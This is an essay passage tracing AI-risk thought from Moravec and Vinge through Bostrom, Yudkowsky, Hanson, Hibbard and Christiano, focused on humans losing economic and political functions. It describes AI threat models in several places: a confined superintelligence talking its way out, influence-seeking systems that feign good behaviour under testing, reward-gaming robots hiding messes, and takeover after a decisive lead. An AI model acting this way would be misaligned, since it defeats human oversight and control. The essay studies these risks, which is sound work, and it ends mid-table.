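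In Moravec's account, people would live comfortably and scatter from the big cities into small "tribes", some of which would copy an earlier period as the Amish do. Companies would compete to amuse them. His models were Switzerland and the Gulf monarchies, where foreign workers do the work that robots would do. He chose Kuwait and Saudi Arabia because their citizens seemed content, and did not ask how much say those citizens had in government.

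In the automated economy Moravec predicted, companies would need no human workers, since computers would handle policy, law, engineering and research. Companies would keep their current legal status. They could own property and make contracts but would have no right to life, so the authorities could fine or dissolve a company even if there were nobody in it to imprison. People would influence companies as customers and as voters. Robots would have no vote, and Moravec called the vote "one of the very few advantages humans retain". Voters' main job would be to protect their pensions.

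### Whether Moravec's safeguards are technical or legal

Most of his safeguards are both legal and technical. Taxation, dissolution and the exclusion of robots from the vote are purely legal. His most ambitious safeguard is law written into software. Powerful modules would do a company's planning, and much simpler ones would define which outcomes it finds desirable. Governments would require the simpler modules to contain something like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with weightings for when laws conflict. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat, but it might interpret a law creatively, so the rules would need tuning for a while. If a company still went wrong, "police" clauses would make the law-abiding companies help suppress it. Anti-trust rules would split up any company that grew too large.

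The technical and legal parts of Moravec's safeguards depend on each other. Engineers have to make the software's goals match the law. If they fail in one company, the others can restrain it, but if they make the same mistake in every company, no company can be relied on to restrain the others. If they succeed everywhere, the outcome depends on which laws people pass, and Moravec's own forecast undermines his safeguards. He expected each tribe to set its own taxes, and a tribe that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away. He also expected companies to build detailed models of human psychology and to manipulate their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers", and wrote that the machines doing this would be "just doing their job".

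Those customers are also the voters who are supposed to write the laws that govern the companies, and Moravec did not explain what would stop a company from using the same skill on them before a vote on taxes. Legislators could build in a law against this, but voters would first have to notice that they needed one.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reprints a blunter passage from *Robot*, in which Moravec argues that in a completely free market, robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He saw some breathing room because governments collect taxes and can spend them on supporting people. In this scenario, ordinary competition causes absolute disempowerment, and the protection against it is political. In a 1995 interview, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, Moravec said that crafting the machines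 "and the corporate laws that control them" would be the most important thing humanity ever does, so he did not think good engineering would be enough.

### Vinge's two claims

Moravec's scheme requires governments to keep their rules even when a rival could gain by dropping them. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did not expect such restraint to last. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's sentence about the last invention, including its condition that the machine be docile, and replied that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

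Vinge argued that competition makes this impossible to prevent. Every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. The argument applies even if the machines are perfectly obedient, because they would give the same advantage, and governments and firms would have the same reason not to fall behind.

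Vinge's claim about confinement was a reply to Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology and had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by physically confining them or binding them with rules. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have five years to think in under three minutes of the masters' time, and could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set him free. The argument does not depend on competition, so it would also apply to a single world government with no rivals. Vinge assumed, but did not argue, that the machine would want to get out as a human prisoner would.

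Vinge combines the two claims when he discusses Drexler's other method, building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous kind. This argument assumes that safety reduces performance and that people will choose performance over safety. If safe machines worked just as well, competition would do no harm here. A buyer without rivals could also accept a less able machine. Vinge offered no evidence that the loss of performance must be large, and safety helps to sell some products. Few airlines would gain by buying a faster aircraft that crashed more often. However, an airline knows when its aircraft crash, while a firm might not see the risk it took with a superhuman adviser until it was too late.

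The essay argues that competition will prevent people from choosing not to build the machines, and that the machines could not be kept confined once built. Together, these claims make his pessimism look more unified than it is, because they describe separate problems. A reliable method of confinement would not end the race to build the machines, nor would an enforceable treaty make them any easier to confine.

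Vinge also wrote, mostly in passing, about machines taking over economic and governance functions. He expected automation to replace ever higher-level jobs, so that a shrinking elite would do the truly productive work. He repeated Drexler's remark about nanotechnology that governments might decide they no longer need citizens. This would be a loss of implicit influence. Even in the best outcome he could imagine, he suggested, people who stayed as they are might get only "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

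### Joy and the passage he reprinted

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published his essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He had been reading a preprint of Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quotes a passage on intelligent machines and names its author only on the next page. The passage came from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which two American newspapers had published under duress. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years, and one gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage and felt he had to confront it.

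The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people can, and then considers two cases. In one, people let the machines make all their own decisions. Kaczynski supposed that people would let machines decide more and more because the results were better, until the decisions that keep society running were too complex for people to make intelligently. People could not then switch the machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide". He did not suppose that people would hand over power on purpose or that machines would seize it.

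In the other case, people keep control of the machines, but ordinary people might control only their own cars and computers, while a tiny elite controls the large systems. Kaczynski wrote that better techniques would give this elite more control over the masses than earlier elites had, and that it would no longer need the masses to work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A kinder one might use propaganda or other methods to lower the birth rate until the rest died out, or it might look after people, give them hobbies and treat anyone who was dissatisfied. He wrote that those people might be happy, but they would not be free.

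The drift case is Butler's argument with more capable machines, which people could still switch off but don't dare to. The passage makes no prediction about how these machines would behave, so a malfunction is possible but not assumed. The elite case is closer to what Wiener called the real danger in 1950, except that the rulers no longer need anyone's labour. The machines do what their owners want, and everyone else has lost both explicit and implicit influence.

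Kaczynski treated the two cases as alternatives, but by his own reasoning one could lead to the other. If running society becomes too complex for people to understand, the elite will not understand it either. Its members would take the machines' advice for the same reason as everyone else, and could go from control to dependence within a generation. To stay in control, the elite would have to keep enough skilled people to check the machines, and those people would regain some influence.

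Joy was surprised to find that Moravec's *Robot* supported Kaczynski's argument. He took his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer. Hillis, referring to Kurzweil's idea that people would merge with robots, replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This was an odd reassurance, because Butler had given the same reason for thinking that nobody would resist.

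Most of Joy's essay is about a different danger. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could copy themselves, so that a laboratory accident or one malicious person might do enormous damage. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. As a precedent, he cited America's unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons, followed by the 1972 convention against them. This is weak evidence against Vinge's claim that restraint never holds, because the Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly kept a large weapons programme going, and biological weapons were never a way for companies to make money. Joy saw that commerce would make the new technologies far harder to police.

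Relinquishment also addresses the danger of self-copying machines better than the danger described in the passage that first alarmed him. A ban might stop a laboratory from building a robot that reproduces, but it would not affect a ministry that uses ordinary software to decide who gets a benefit. In Kaczynski's account, dependence grows out of many decisions like the ministry's.

In a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid recalled that futurists of the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home while pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. This is a fair warning about forecasts like those of Moravec, Vinge and Joy, but it has less force against Weizenbaum, whose examples were already in use.

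### Loss of functions without a faulty machine

All of these writers except Winner had some malfunction in mind, whether a programming error, a rogue company, an escaping prisoner or a self-copying robot. Most of what they said about dependence would still apply if engineers had prevented these malfunctions. Policymakers would still be following rules they did not know, and Moravec's voters would still be living on pensions from companies that could steer them at will. Even if Vinge's prisoner stayed locked up, the firms and governments competing to use him would have just as much reason to hand him their work.

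The writers disagreed about why people would lose these functions, and so about what might help. Software that people could read and understand would have helped Weizenbaum's policymakers a great deal, but it would do much less for Moravec's pensioners, who could understand their situation and still have nothing the companies need except their purchases and their votes.

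## 2000 to 2014: The control problem moves to the centre

Joy's essay of 2000 grouped several dangers together. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted such dangers by how they would end. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He called sudden extinctions bangs. In a crunch, humanity survives but never develops into posthumanity, meaning beings far more capable than today's people. In a shriek, humanity becomes posthuman but achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

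A badly programmed superintelligence could cause a bang. For example, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. A superintelligence could cause a shriek by taking over and putting a faulty goal into effect, as could a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. In the second case, the machine does what its owners want, as in the danger that Wiener described in 1950. The erosion of human values by evolution is a whimper, and it could happen without a faulty machine or a small group in control. Bostrom thought this erosion might take a long time but would be hard to halt once under way, so choices made soon could decide whether it ever began.

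In 2002, Bostrom kept the two concerns apart, and control did not yet dominate. His rough ranking of the bangs, offered as a basis for discussion, put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people might be living in.

Bostrom's categories depend on what happens to the things people value, and only indirectly on who makes the decisions. A world where every office ran like the faithful permit system, and everyone was healthy and rich but had no say, would be an existential disaster only if losing self-government meant losing a large part of people's potential. Bostrom noted that identifying a shriek requires first knowing what is desirable. Relative disempowerment could therefore fall outside his list, while a whimper could happen with the descendants of today's people still holding every post.

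### Competition and the singleton

Bostrom explained the whimper in a companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he argued against the assumption that evolution tends to produce more worthwhile forms of life. He supposed that people could transfer their minds to computers. These uploads could copy themselves far faster than people can raise children, which would speed up selection among them just as much. If some kinds of upload earned more and made more copies, they would soon outnumber the rest.

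In one of his scenarios, uploads outsource their abilities. An upload that does accounts once a month can rent an arithmetic module more cheaply than it can maintain one. It might later rent modules to put its thoughts into words and to manage its affairs. Uploads that kept all their abilities would fall behind. The most productive arrangement of modules need not resemble a mind, so there might eventually be much intelligent activity and no consciousness. In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy music, jokes and friendship because these tastes helped their ancestors, or at least did not hold them back much. A future economy might reward agents that have no such tastes and spend all their time earning and copying themselves.

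Both scenarios could happen without anything malfunctioning. Each rented module could do exactly what its customer paid for, and each customer could have a good reason to rent it. But the argument requires that agents differ in how much they spend on things that don't help them compete, that copies inherit this difference, and that competition is strong enough for it to matter. A very rich agent with secure property could keep enjoying music for a long time, even if music didn't help it compete.

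An agent or country that gave up some competitiveness to keep what it valued would only shrink relative to those that did not. Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a global policy to change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing agents that lack valued traits and subsidising those that have them. This would need what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) argued that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent agencies might not.

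A singleton could be a world democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or a moral code with effective means of enforcement. Bostrom's 2004 proposal was therefore a political answer to a political problem, and did not require a superintelligent machine. But a singleton strong enough to hold back evolution permanently could also keep a bad policy in place permanently, so using one to prevent a whimper could produce the repressive world government that Bostrom had listed among the shrieks.

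### Yudkowsky's two kinds of failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its researchers doubted that any treaty restricting AI would last, for much the same reason as Vinge, and hoped instead to build machines whose benevolent goals would stay stable as they improved themselves. Yudkowsky called such machines Friendly AI. His essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2008), written for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, divides failures to build one into two kinds. In a philosophical failure, the builders choose the wrong goal, so the machine would do harm even if it worked as planned. In a technical failure, they choose a good goal, but the machine does not do what they expect.

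His example of philosophical failure is the many early communists who sincerely but wrongly expected communism to make people happy. A programmer who built an AI to bring about communism, libertarianism or any other political system could make the same mistake with far more power. The programmer would have fixed the means, a particular way of organising society, and left the machine no way to reconsider it if it made people miserable.

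Yudkowsky's example of technical failure was a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested training simple machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and posture, then building what they learned into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a response to a draft of the essay, Hibbard objected that this assumes a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a picture from a face.

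Hibbard is right about what the machine would know, but a machine can know the difference and still pursue the pictures if its makers fixed its values with an earlier, cruder classifier. His objection works better for a design in which the machine's values improve along with its knowledge, and his later work moved towards such a design.

Yudkowsky treated the running of society as something a programmer might wrongly write into an AI's goal. His remedy was to program the ends and let the machine work out the means, including institutions. He proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and hoped that AI projects with opposing politics could all accept it. Under this proposal, people would delegate even the choice of how to govern themselves to the machine.

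The permit office whose software works as intended fits neither category well. The programmers chose a reasonable target, and the software meets it. The city council, the staff who retired and the builders who wanted quick permits together caused the loss of skilled reviewers. One could call that loss a philosophical failure because nobody had aimed at a good outcome for the city as a whole, but the programmers were not choosing a target for the whole city.

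### The argument that merged the concerns

Yudkowsky could treat the government of society as a question about a machine's goal because he expected one machine to end up in charge. Neither he nor Bostrom set out the reasoning in exactly these steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Once a machine can design better machines, its capability rises very fast, in what Good had called an intelligence explosion.
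2. The first system to get that far gains a decisive lead, which no rival or government can close in time.
3. A system with such a lead can take over every economic and government function, or decide who performs it.
4. Nobody can correct the system afterwards, so its goal determines what it does with those functions.
5. Therefore its goal settles everything, including whether people keep any functions at all.

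Someone who accepts this has little reason to study how ministries lose their skilled staff. If the machine's goal is bad, people lose everything at once, however many competent officials they have. If the goal is good, the machine will protect people's skills and institutions as far as these matter to them. Working on the goal therefore seems to address both concerns, and the time before the explosion matters mainly as time to get the goal right.

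If progress is slow, the second step no longer follows from the first. If a leading system takes ten years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, rivals have time to copy it, hire its engineers and steal its code, and governments have time to respond. Several systems then share the work of the economy, and each system's goal determines only what that system does. The overall result also depends on laws, bargaining and what competition rewards, and these can push people out of their roles even if every system has a goal its owner is happy with. Bostrom's argument about evolution applies to this kind of world.

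The second step of the argument needs progress to be concentrated as well as fast, because progress can be fast everywhere at once. The economist Robin Hanson concluded in the 1990s that software copies of human workers could make the world economy double in a matter of months, but he expected the growth to be spread over many owners. A state could also win a decisive lead slowly, by conquest or by outgrowing its rivals, and the later steps would then apply without any explosion.

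Even if all the steps hold, the conclusion is easy to overstate. A machine with a good goal might look after people perfectly, but they would keep their functions only because it allowed them to. In the comments on *Singletons Rule OK*, a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that a singleton can dissolve itself, whereas nobody could call back a wave of self-copying colonists. A benevolent machine could therefore hand power back. Its makers would have to decide in advance whether it should, or leave that political question to the machine.

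### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated for weeks, in blog posts, whether one AI system would pull ahead of the others. The posts appeared in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.) Hanson expected the most important machines to be "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. *Total Tech Wars* (Hanson, 2008) described two ways they might arrive. If people could scan and model brains long before computers were cheap, ems would gradually displace human workers as the cost of computing fell. If one group made the last modelling breakthrough when computers already cost far less than human wages, that group could suddenly become enormously rich.

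Hanson thought that even a very rich group would not necessarily take over the world, because most conflicts take place within systems of peace and property, where the winners seldom do others much harm by spending their gains. He was more afraid that people would come to see the technology as a total war, since such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. A firm that expects its rivals to seek conquest rather than trade has to race them instead of depending on them.

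Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's warning about self-fulfilling wars applies only if the technological landscape is somewhat steep. In that case, a participant can pull ahead by compounding its gains, but sharing technology prevents this. If the landscape is smooth, nobody comes to dominate even if participants keep their discoveries to themselves. If it has cliffs, a single further discovery can give one participant the option of taking over the world, even if everyone shared everything up to the day before. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the somewhat steep case and AI in the case with cliffs.

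The merging argument holds on a cliff, fails on smooth ground, and in between depends on what people do. The dispute was therefore largely about which landscape AI belongs to, and Yudkowsky's evidence for cliffs was thin. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of positions he deliberately did not justify, he held that a well-designed mind would need far less data and computation than a human, so a small group of programmers could supply what it needed to learn at first. That would explain how a small project could overtake the world, but it would not show that no other project could do the same a month later.

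Yudkowsky had a better argument for the step from a decisive lead to a takeover. He argued that an AI that does not care about people might gain 10 units of what it wants by sharing its technology and trading, but 1,000 by taking everything, so it would choose to take everything. Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight, but complained that Yudkowsky had not defined "unfriendly". He also wanted "a damn good additional argument" for thinking that AI was more winner-take-all than any earlier technology. This was a fair demand, because Yudkowsky's payoff argument assumes a decisive lead and does not establish that any system would get one.

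James Miller, an economist who contributed to the debate, suggested that Hanson was describing the period after the first ems and Yudkowsky the period after an intelligence explosion, so both could be right if a long gap separated the two events. In that gap, ems could take over one occupation after another under ordinary property law. Even if Yudkowsky was eventually right, people might have lost most of their functions before any single machine took control, and they would be choosing that machine's goal with whatever institutions they had left. A post at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson on what would happen if superintelligence came, though its author doubted that it would.

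Shulman raised a different problem for Hanson's peaceful economy. People could live off their capital there only if the ems stayed obedient, but a government could also use obedient ems to disarm its rivals and set up a singleton. A mechanism that kept ems obedient could therefore make it easier for a few people to take over everyone else's functions, even without an intelligence explosion. This outcome is not certain, because several governments with obedient ems might deter one another.

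In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky said he found a future without a singleton abhorrent, for reasons close to Bostrom's. Agents that can attack one another would waste resources on defence, and a race to colonise space would favour those that cared about nothing else. If minds could not improve themselves fast enough for one to take over, he would want uploads to set up a constitutional system controlled by majority vote, so that their descendants did not have to compete in this way. He therefore accepted that if no machine takes over, people still face a problem that a well-chosen goal for one machine cannot solve.

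His readers were less comfortable with singletons. One wrote that any singleton would have absolute power and that a tyrant would eventually take control of it. Yudkowsky answered that Lord Acton's remark about power corrupting was about human beings and that an AI need not share this weakness, though he conceded that trusting the people who set it up was "not simple". The political problem would then arise when the AI was programmed, which would involve very few people. Hanson said that a singleton should not obviously be rejected if one could choose the kind, but he was wary of the war that might be needed to create it.

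Another reader, Russell, doubted that evolution would have time to do what Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared. A population that keeps doubling needs fewer than a hundred doublings to reach every star in the observable universe, which may be too few generations for much evolution. This objection is stronger against slow changes in colonists than against uploads, which could go through many generations on one computer, and it doesn't apply if ruthless competitors exist at the start. Russell also thought that neighbours could jointly punish anyone who abused captive minds. Shulman replied that Bostrom had given a shared moral code with provisions for its own defence as an example of a singleton. Russell answered that, if so, the world already has one. This is a weakness in the concept, because a definition broad enough to include enforced moral norms makes a singleton less frightening but also makes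 the proposal to create one less informative.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom brought much of this together in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to make AI control a public subject. He asked how long a machine would take to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it took hours or days, two projects would be unlikely to make the transition at the same time, and the leader would probably gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, enough to achieve complete world domination. If it took decades, many projects might keep pace with one another. A transition lasting months or years could lead to either outcome.

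The practical parts of the book are mostly about the first outcome. Bostrom divided control methods into those that limit what a system can do and those that shape its goals. The first group includes confining the system, weakening it, giving it incentives to behave and installing tripwires that shut it down. The second includes writing its goals directly, limiting their scope, and having it work out what people would want on reflection, much as Yudkowsky had proposed. Bostrom doubted that limits on capability would hold for long against a superintelligence, and devoted further chapters to how a machine could acquire human values and which values its makers should choose.

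A separate chapter deals with multipolar scenarios, in which many systems and their owners compete after the transition and none dominates. It covers wages, capital, population and the kinds of mind that would do well in such an economy. Bostrom compared workers to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s as cars and tractors replaced them. People, unlike horses, own capital, and those who kept even a modest share of a vastly larger economy could be rich. The chapter also returns to the outsourcing scenario of 2004, which at the extreme could produce what Bostrom called "a Disneyland with no children", a society of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious.

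Such a society might never trigger a tripwire, because each system could stay within its limits and serve its customers while cheaper arrangements slowly displaced conscious beings. This outcome depends partly on whether consciousness makes workers less efficient, which Bostrom did not claim to know. His chapter shows that control methods do not by themselves settle whether it would happen. He wrote much less there about politics, particularly about whether people who live on capital could keep defending their property once nobody needed their work.

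Bostrom thought a world of many competing systems might later merge into a singleton through a treaty or a further technical breakthrough, and that people's bargaining power by then would affect what kind of singleton it was. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists Hanson's reply to Bostrom's book as "I Still Don't Get Foom". In it, Hanson accepted that machines would probably outdo people at nearly every mental task, but he still could not see how one project, using a tiny part of the world's resources, could quickly go from weakness to world domination.

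### Hibbard's technical answer to a political problem

Hibbard (2015) returned to the subject in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book he first released in 2014. He imagined a corporation called Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion connected to a central AI. From billions of conversations, the AI learns who influences whom, which ideas will spread and how to promote policies that favour the company. Its model of society is too large for any human mind, so it cannot explain what it knows to the chief executive and ask for a decision. The chief executive gives up and tells it to "Maximize profits".

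This story contains both concerns. The chief executive first stops making decisions because she can't understand the situation, and then gives the machine a goal that leaves out every social norm. If she had given it a better goal, she would still have stopped making decisions. Hibbard thought that an unethical AI would defeat people by outwitting them rather than by force, for example by conning them out of their wealth, and that they might never know it had caused their troubles.

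Hibbard's solution was mainly mathematical. An AI would learn human values statistically, because people cannot write them down adequately as rules. It would then rank possible futures by a utility function, a formula that assigns each outcome a score. Because the AI could raise its score by changing what people value, Hibbard proposed judging outcomes at one time by the values of people at another. If outcomes in 2050 are judged by the values people held in 2040, the AI gains nothing by persuading everyone in 2050 to love advertising. He also discussed building in John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives special weight to the worst-off.

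This partly answers the question Moravec had left open of how to stop a company's machines from manipulating the people who are supposed to govern them. It also limits the drift Winner described, in which people come to want whatever their technology provides. But Hibbard wanted the AI to adapt as humanity's values evolve, so it would have to distinguish changes people arrived at themselves from changes its own earlier actions had caused. That would be hard in a society that gets most of its information through AI companions.

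Hibbard did not think mathematics would settle everything. In a chapter on politics, he discusses machines replacing people as workers and soldiers, and warns that differences in wealth could turn into differences in intelligence. He called his design "collectivist and intrusive" and said it went against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He accepted it because a libertarian approach would create competition among AI systems, and safety constraints on competing systems might be hard to enforce. Like Bostrom in 2004, he accepted some concentration of power to avoid the effects of competition.

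Hibbard's utility function could give the poorest person great weight even if no employer or army needed her, but this would protect her only as long as the people running the system left that weight in place. A human soldier can refuse a general's order to fire on a crowd. A mechanical soldier would refuse only if its makers had given it a goal that required refusal and nobody had since changed that goal. Hibbard wanted the developers of advanced AI to represent the interests of all future humans and to be transparent about their work. If the developers declined, people who weren't needed as workers or soldiers would have fewer ways to force them to do so.

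## 2015 to 2023: Risks from many systems and many institutions

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hibbard wrote about machines far more capable than any that existed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) looked for problems that machine-learning researchers could start experimenting on. They thought discussions of superintelligence could easily become speculative and imprecise, and that an imaginary office-cleaning robot would illustrate many of the same difficulties.

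### Accidents in one system

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) is about accidents, in which a system built for a task produces harmful and unexpected results. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective, so that a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster, or covers up messes because it is rewarded for not seeing any. The objective may be right but impractical to check often. A robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones can't ask everyone in the office about every object. Or the learning process may be at fault, as when the robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or cleans an office with harsh materials that worked well in a factory.

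In each case, one system fails to do what its designer had in mind. The permit system that applies the building code faithfully does what its designers intended, so it does not count as an accident in this sense. Amodei and colleagues knowingly left such cases out. They listed the economic and social consequences of machine learning as a related problem and said they strongly supported work on it. They did not argue that accidents mattered more. But they also noted that people often used "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents. Someone who worked on AI safety in that sense would not be working on the loss of human functions.

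One idea in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, penalising a system for gaining influence over its surroundings, comes closer to that concern. The paper discusses an existing measure called empowerment, which is the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state, or roughly how precisely the agent can steer what happens. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment and would have more with a key. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that empowerment measures precision, not impact. For example, a system that can only choose whether to press a button that cuts off power to a million homes has at most one bit of empowerment. Even a better measure would apply to one system at a time, so a city could give a thousand systems one small decision each without any of them exceeding a limit on influence.

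They also thought that systems that only give recommendations usually have limited potential for harm. This is true only while users read the recommendations critically. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original paper's problems with real cases to find aspects that its framing of safety does not adequately address.

### Structural risk

By 2019, people who worked on AI policy usually divided its risks into accidents and misuse, such as making fake videos to disrupt an election. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that people using these categories focus on the last step before the harm, such as the actions of a careless engineer or a malicious user, even when changing that person's behaviour might barely change the risk. After an avalanche, they wrote, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than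 what set it off. They proposed adding a structural perspective. Structural risk comes from the incentives and environment in which people use AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. Suppose AI becomes good enough at processing sensor data to find missile submarines that used to be safe. A state that fears losing its submarines has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. War becomes more likely without an accident or misuse in the usual sense, because the software works correctly and the navy is using it for its normal purpose. The fighting itself need not involve any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible this scenario is.

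They also considered how incentives cause failures that look purely technical. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars while the chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but so would regulation or liability that applied to every competitor.

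It is unclear which harms belong in the new category. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that to him "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The submarine case fits this description, but the Uber crash does not, because people at Uber made a choice they can reasonably be blamed for. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that defining structural risks as those with especially important structural causes gives the category vague boundaries. It is probably more useful to ask how much incentives contributed to a harm than whether the harm was structural.

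Structural risk is also much broader than people losing their functions to AI. A nuclear war could begin in the way Zwetsloot and Dafoe described even if human officials made every decision. They mentioned worker displacement as another structural effect, but did not discuss what workers lose politically when employers stop needing them.

### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, combined competition and faulty training in one account, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). He thought the standard picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its makers by surprise, was probably wrong. He described in two parts what he expected if people failed to solve intent alignment.

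The first part begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone trying to get Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and see which ones work. There is no such test for helping Bob decide whether Alice would make society better, because the answer may take years to appear and depends on what Bob wants. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime.

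Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, so it helps much more with goals that can be measured. Institutions that use it would set it measurable targets in place of what they actually want, and for a while this would work. A police force might use software to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, and at first the software might do so by improving policing. Later, it would get better results by hiding failures and discouraging complaints. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they tried to use their profits to change the world, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

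People would notice some of these problems and fix them by choosing better measures or banning particular abuses. As the systems became more complex, people would no longer be able to work out the fixes by reasoning either, and would have to find them by trial and error, which would need its own measurable target. Meanwhile people would be getting richer, and educated observers would disagree in good faith about whether anything had gone wrong. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thought people might lose any real ability to influence where society was going, and that there might be no single moment when everyone recognised the loss.

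The second part is about how training could produce AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out a very large number of policies, meaning ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that score well. If one of these policies seeks influence for its own sake and understands its situation, it will score well, because doing the assigned job is a good way to be given more influence. The score therefore can't distinguish it from a policy that aims only to do the job.

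Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and few goals match what its designers intended. On the other hand, training changes a system's behavior gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending. If influence-seeking did appear, testing could make it worse, because developers who give more responsibility to systems that seem nice also reward any system that is good at seeming nice. Once AI systems can outthink the people checking them, other AI systems have to do the checking, and their training can go wrong in the same way.

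Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as good behaviour helped them gain influence. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then leave people unable to recover if many automated systems failed at once. At that point the systems would gain more by securing influence after the collapse than by continuing to cooperate. People could also lose control quietly. For example, generals in a highly automated army might issue an order and find that the automated systems did not carry it out.

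One reader objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have a reason to police one another. World leaders could all launch coups at the same time, the reader noted, but they don't. Another replied that many Chinese generals did become warlords in the same period without any strong agreement. The objection still exposes a gap in the second part, where Christiano explained why individual systems might turn on people but said less about why enough of them would do so together.

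Christiano presented both parts as what happens when people fail to solve intent alignment, but the first part is also largely a failure of institutions. The second part describes a technical failure, because training has produced systems with the wrong goals and tests have failed to find them. The first part has a technical cause too, because engineers know how to train a system on what they can measure but not on what people want. If they learned, a police chief could ask for less crime and get it, but she would still have to want that more than good figures before the next election. A police force that promotes officers for reducing complaints will have trouble even if it uses no software.

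Christiano thought the period in his first part might be short, although it can sound like Butler's slow loss of control. In replies to readers, he said AI systems might take over by force perhaps a year or so after things went wrong. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was people's last chance to act. He also said people would more likely than not solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

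### From one person and one system to many of each

Christiano's police force has one system and one boss. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, set out what changes when there are more of either. They distinguished four kinds of delegation. In their terms, such as "single/multi", the first word refers to the people or organisations that delegate, and the second to the AI systems. The permit office could be any of the four:

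| Delegation | In the permit office | A problem it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Single/single** | The planning director uses one system | The system may not do what she wants |
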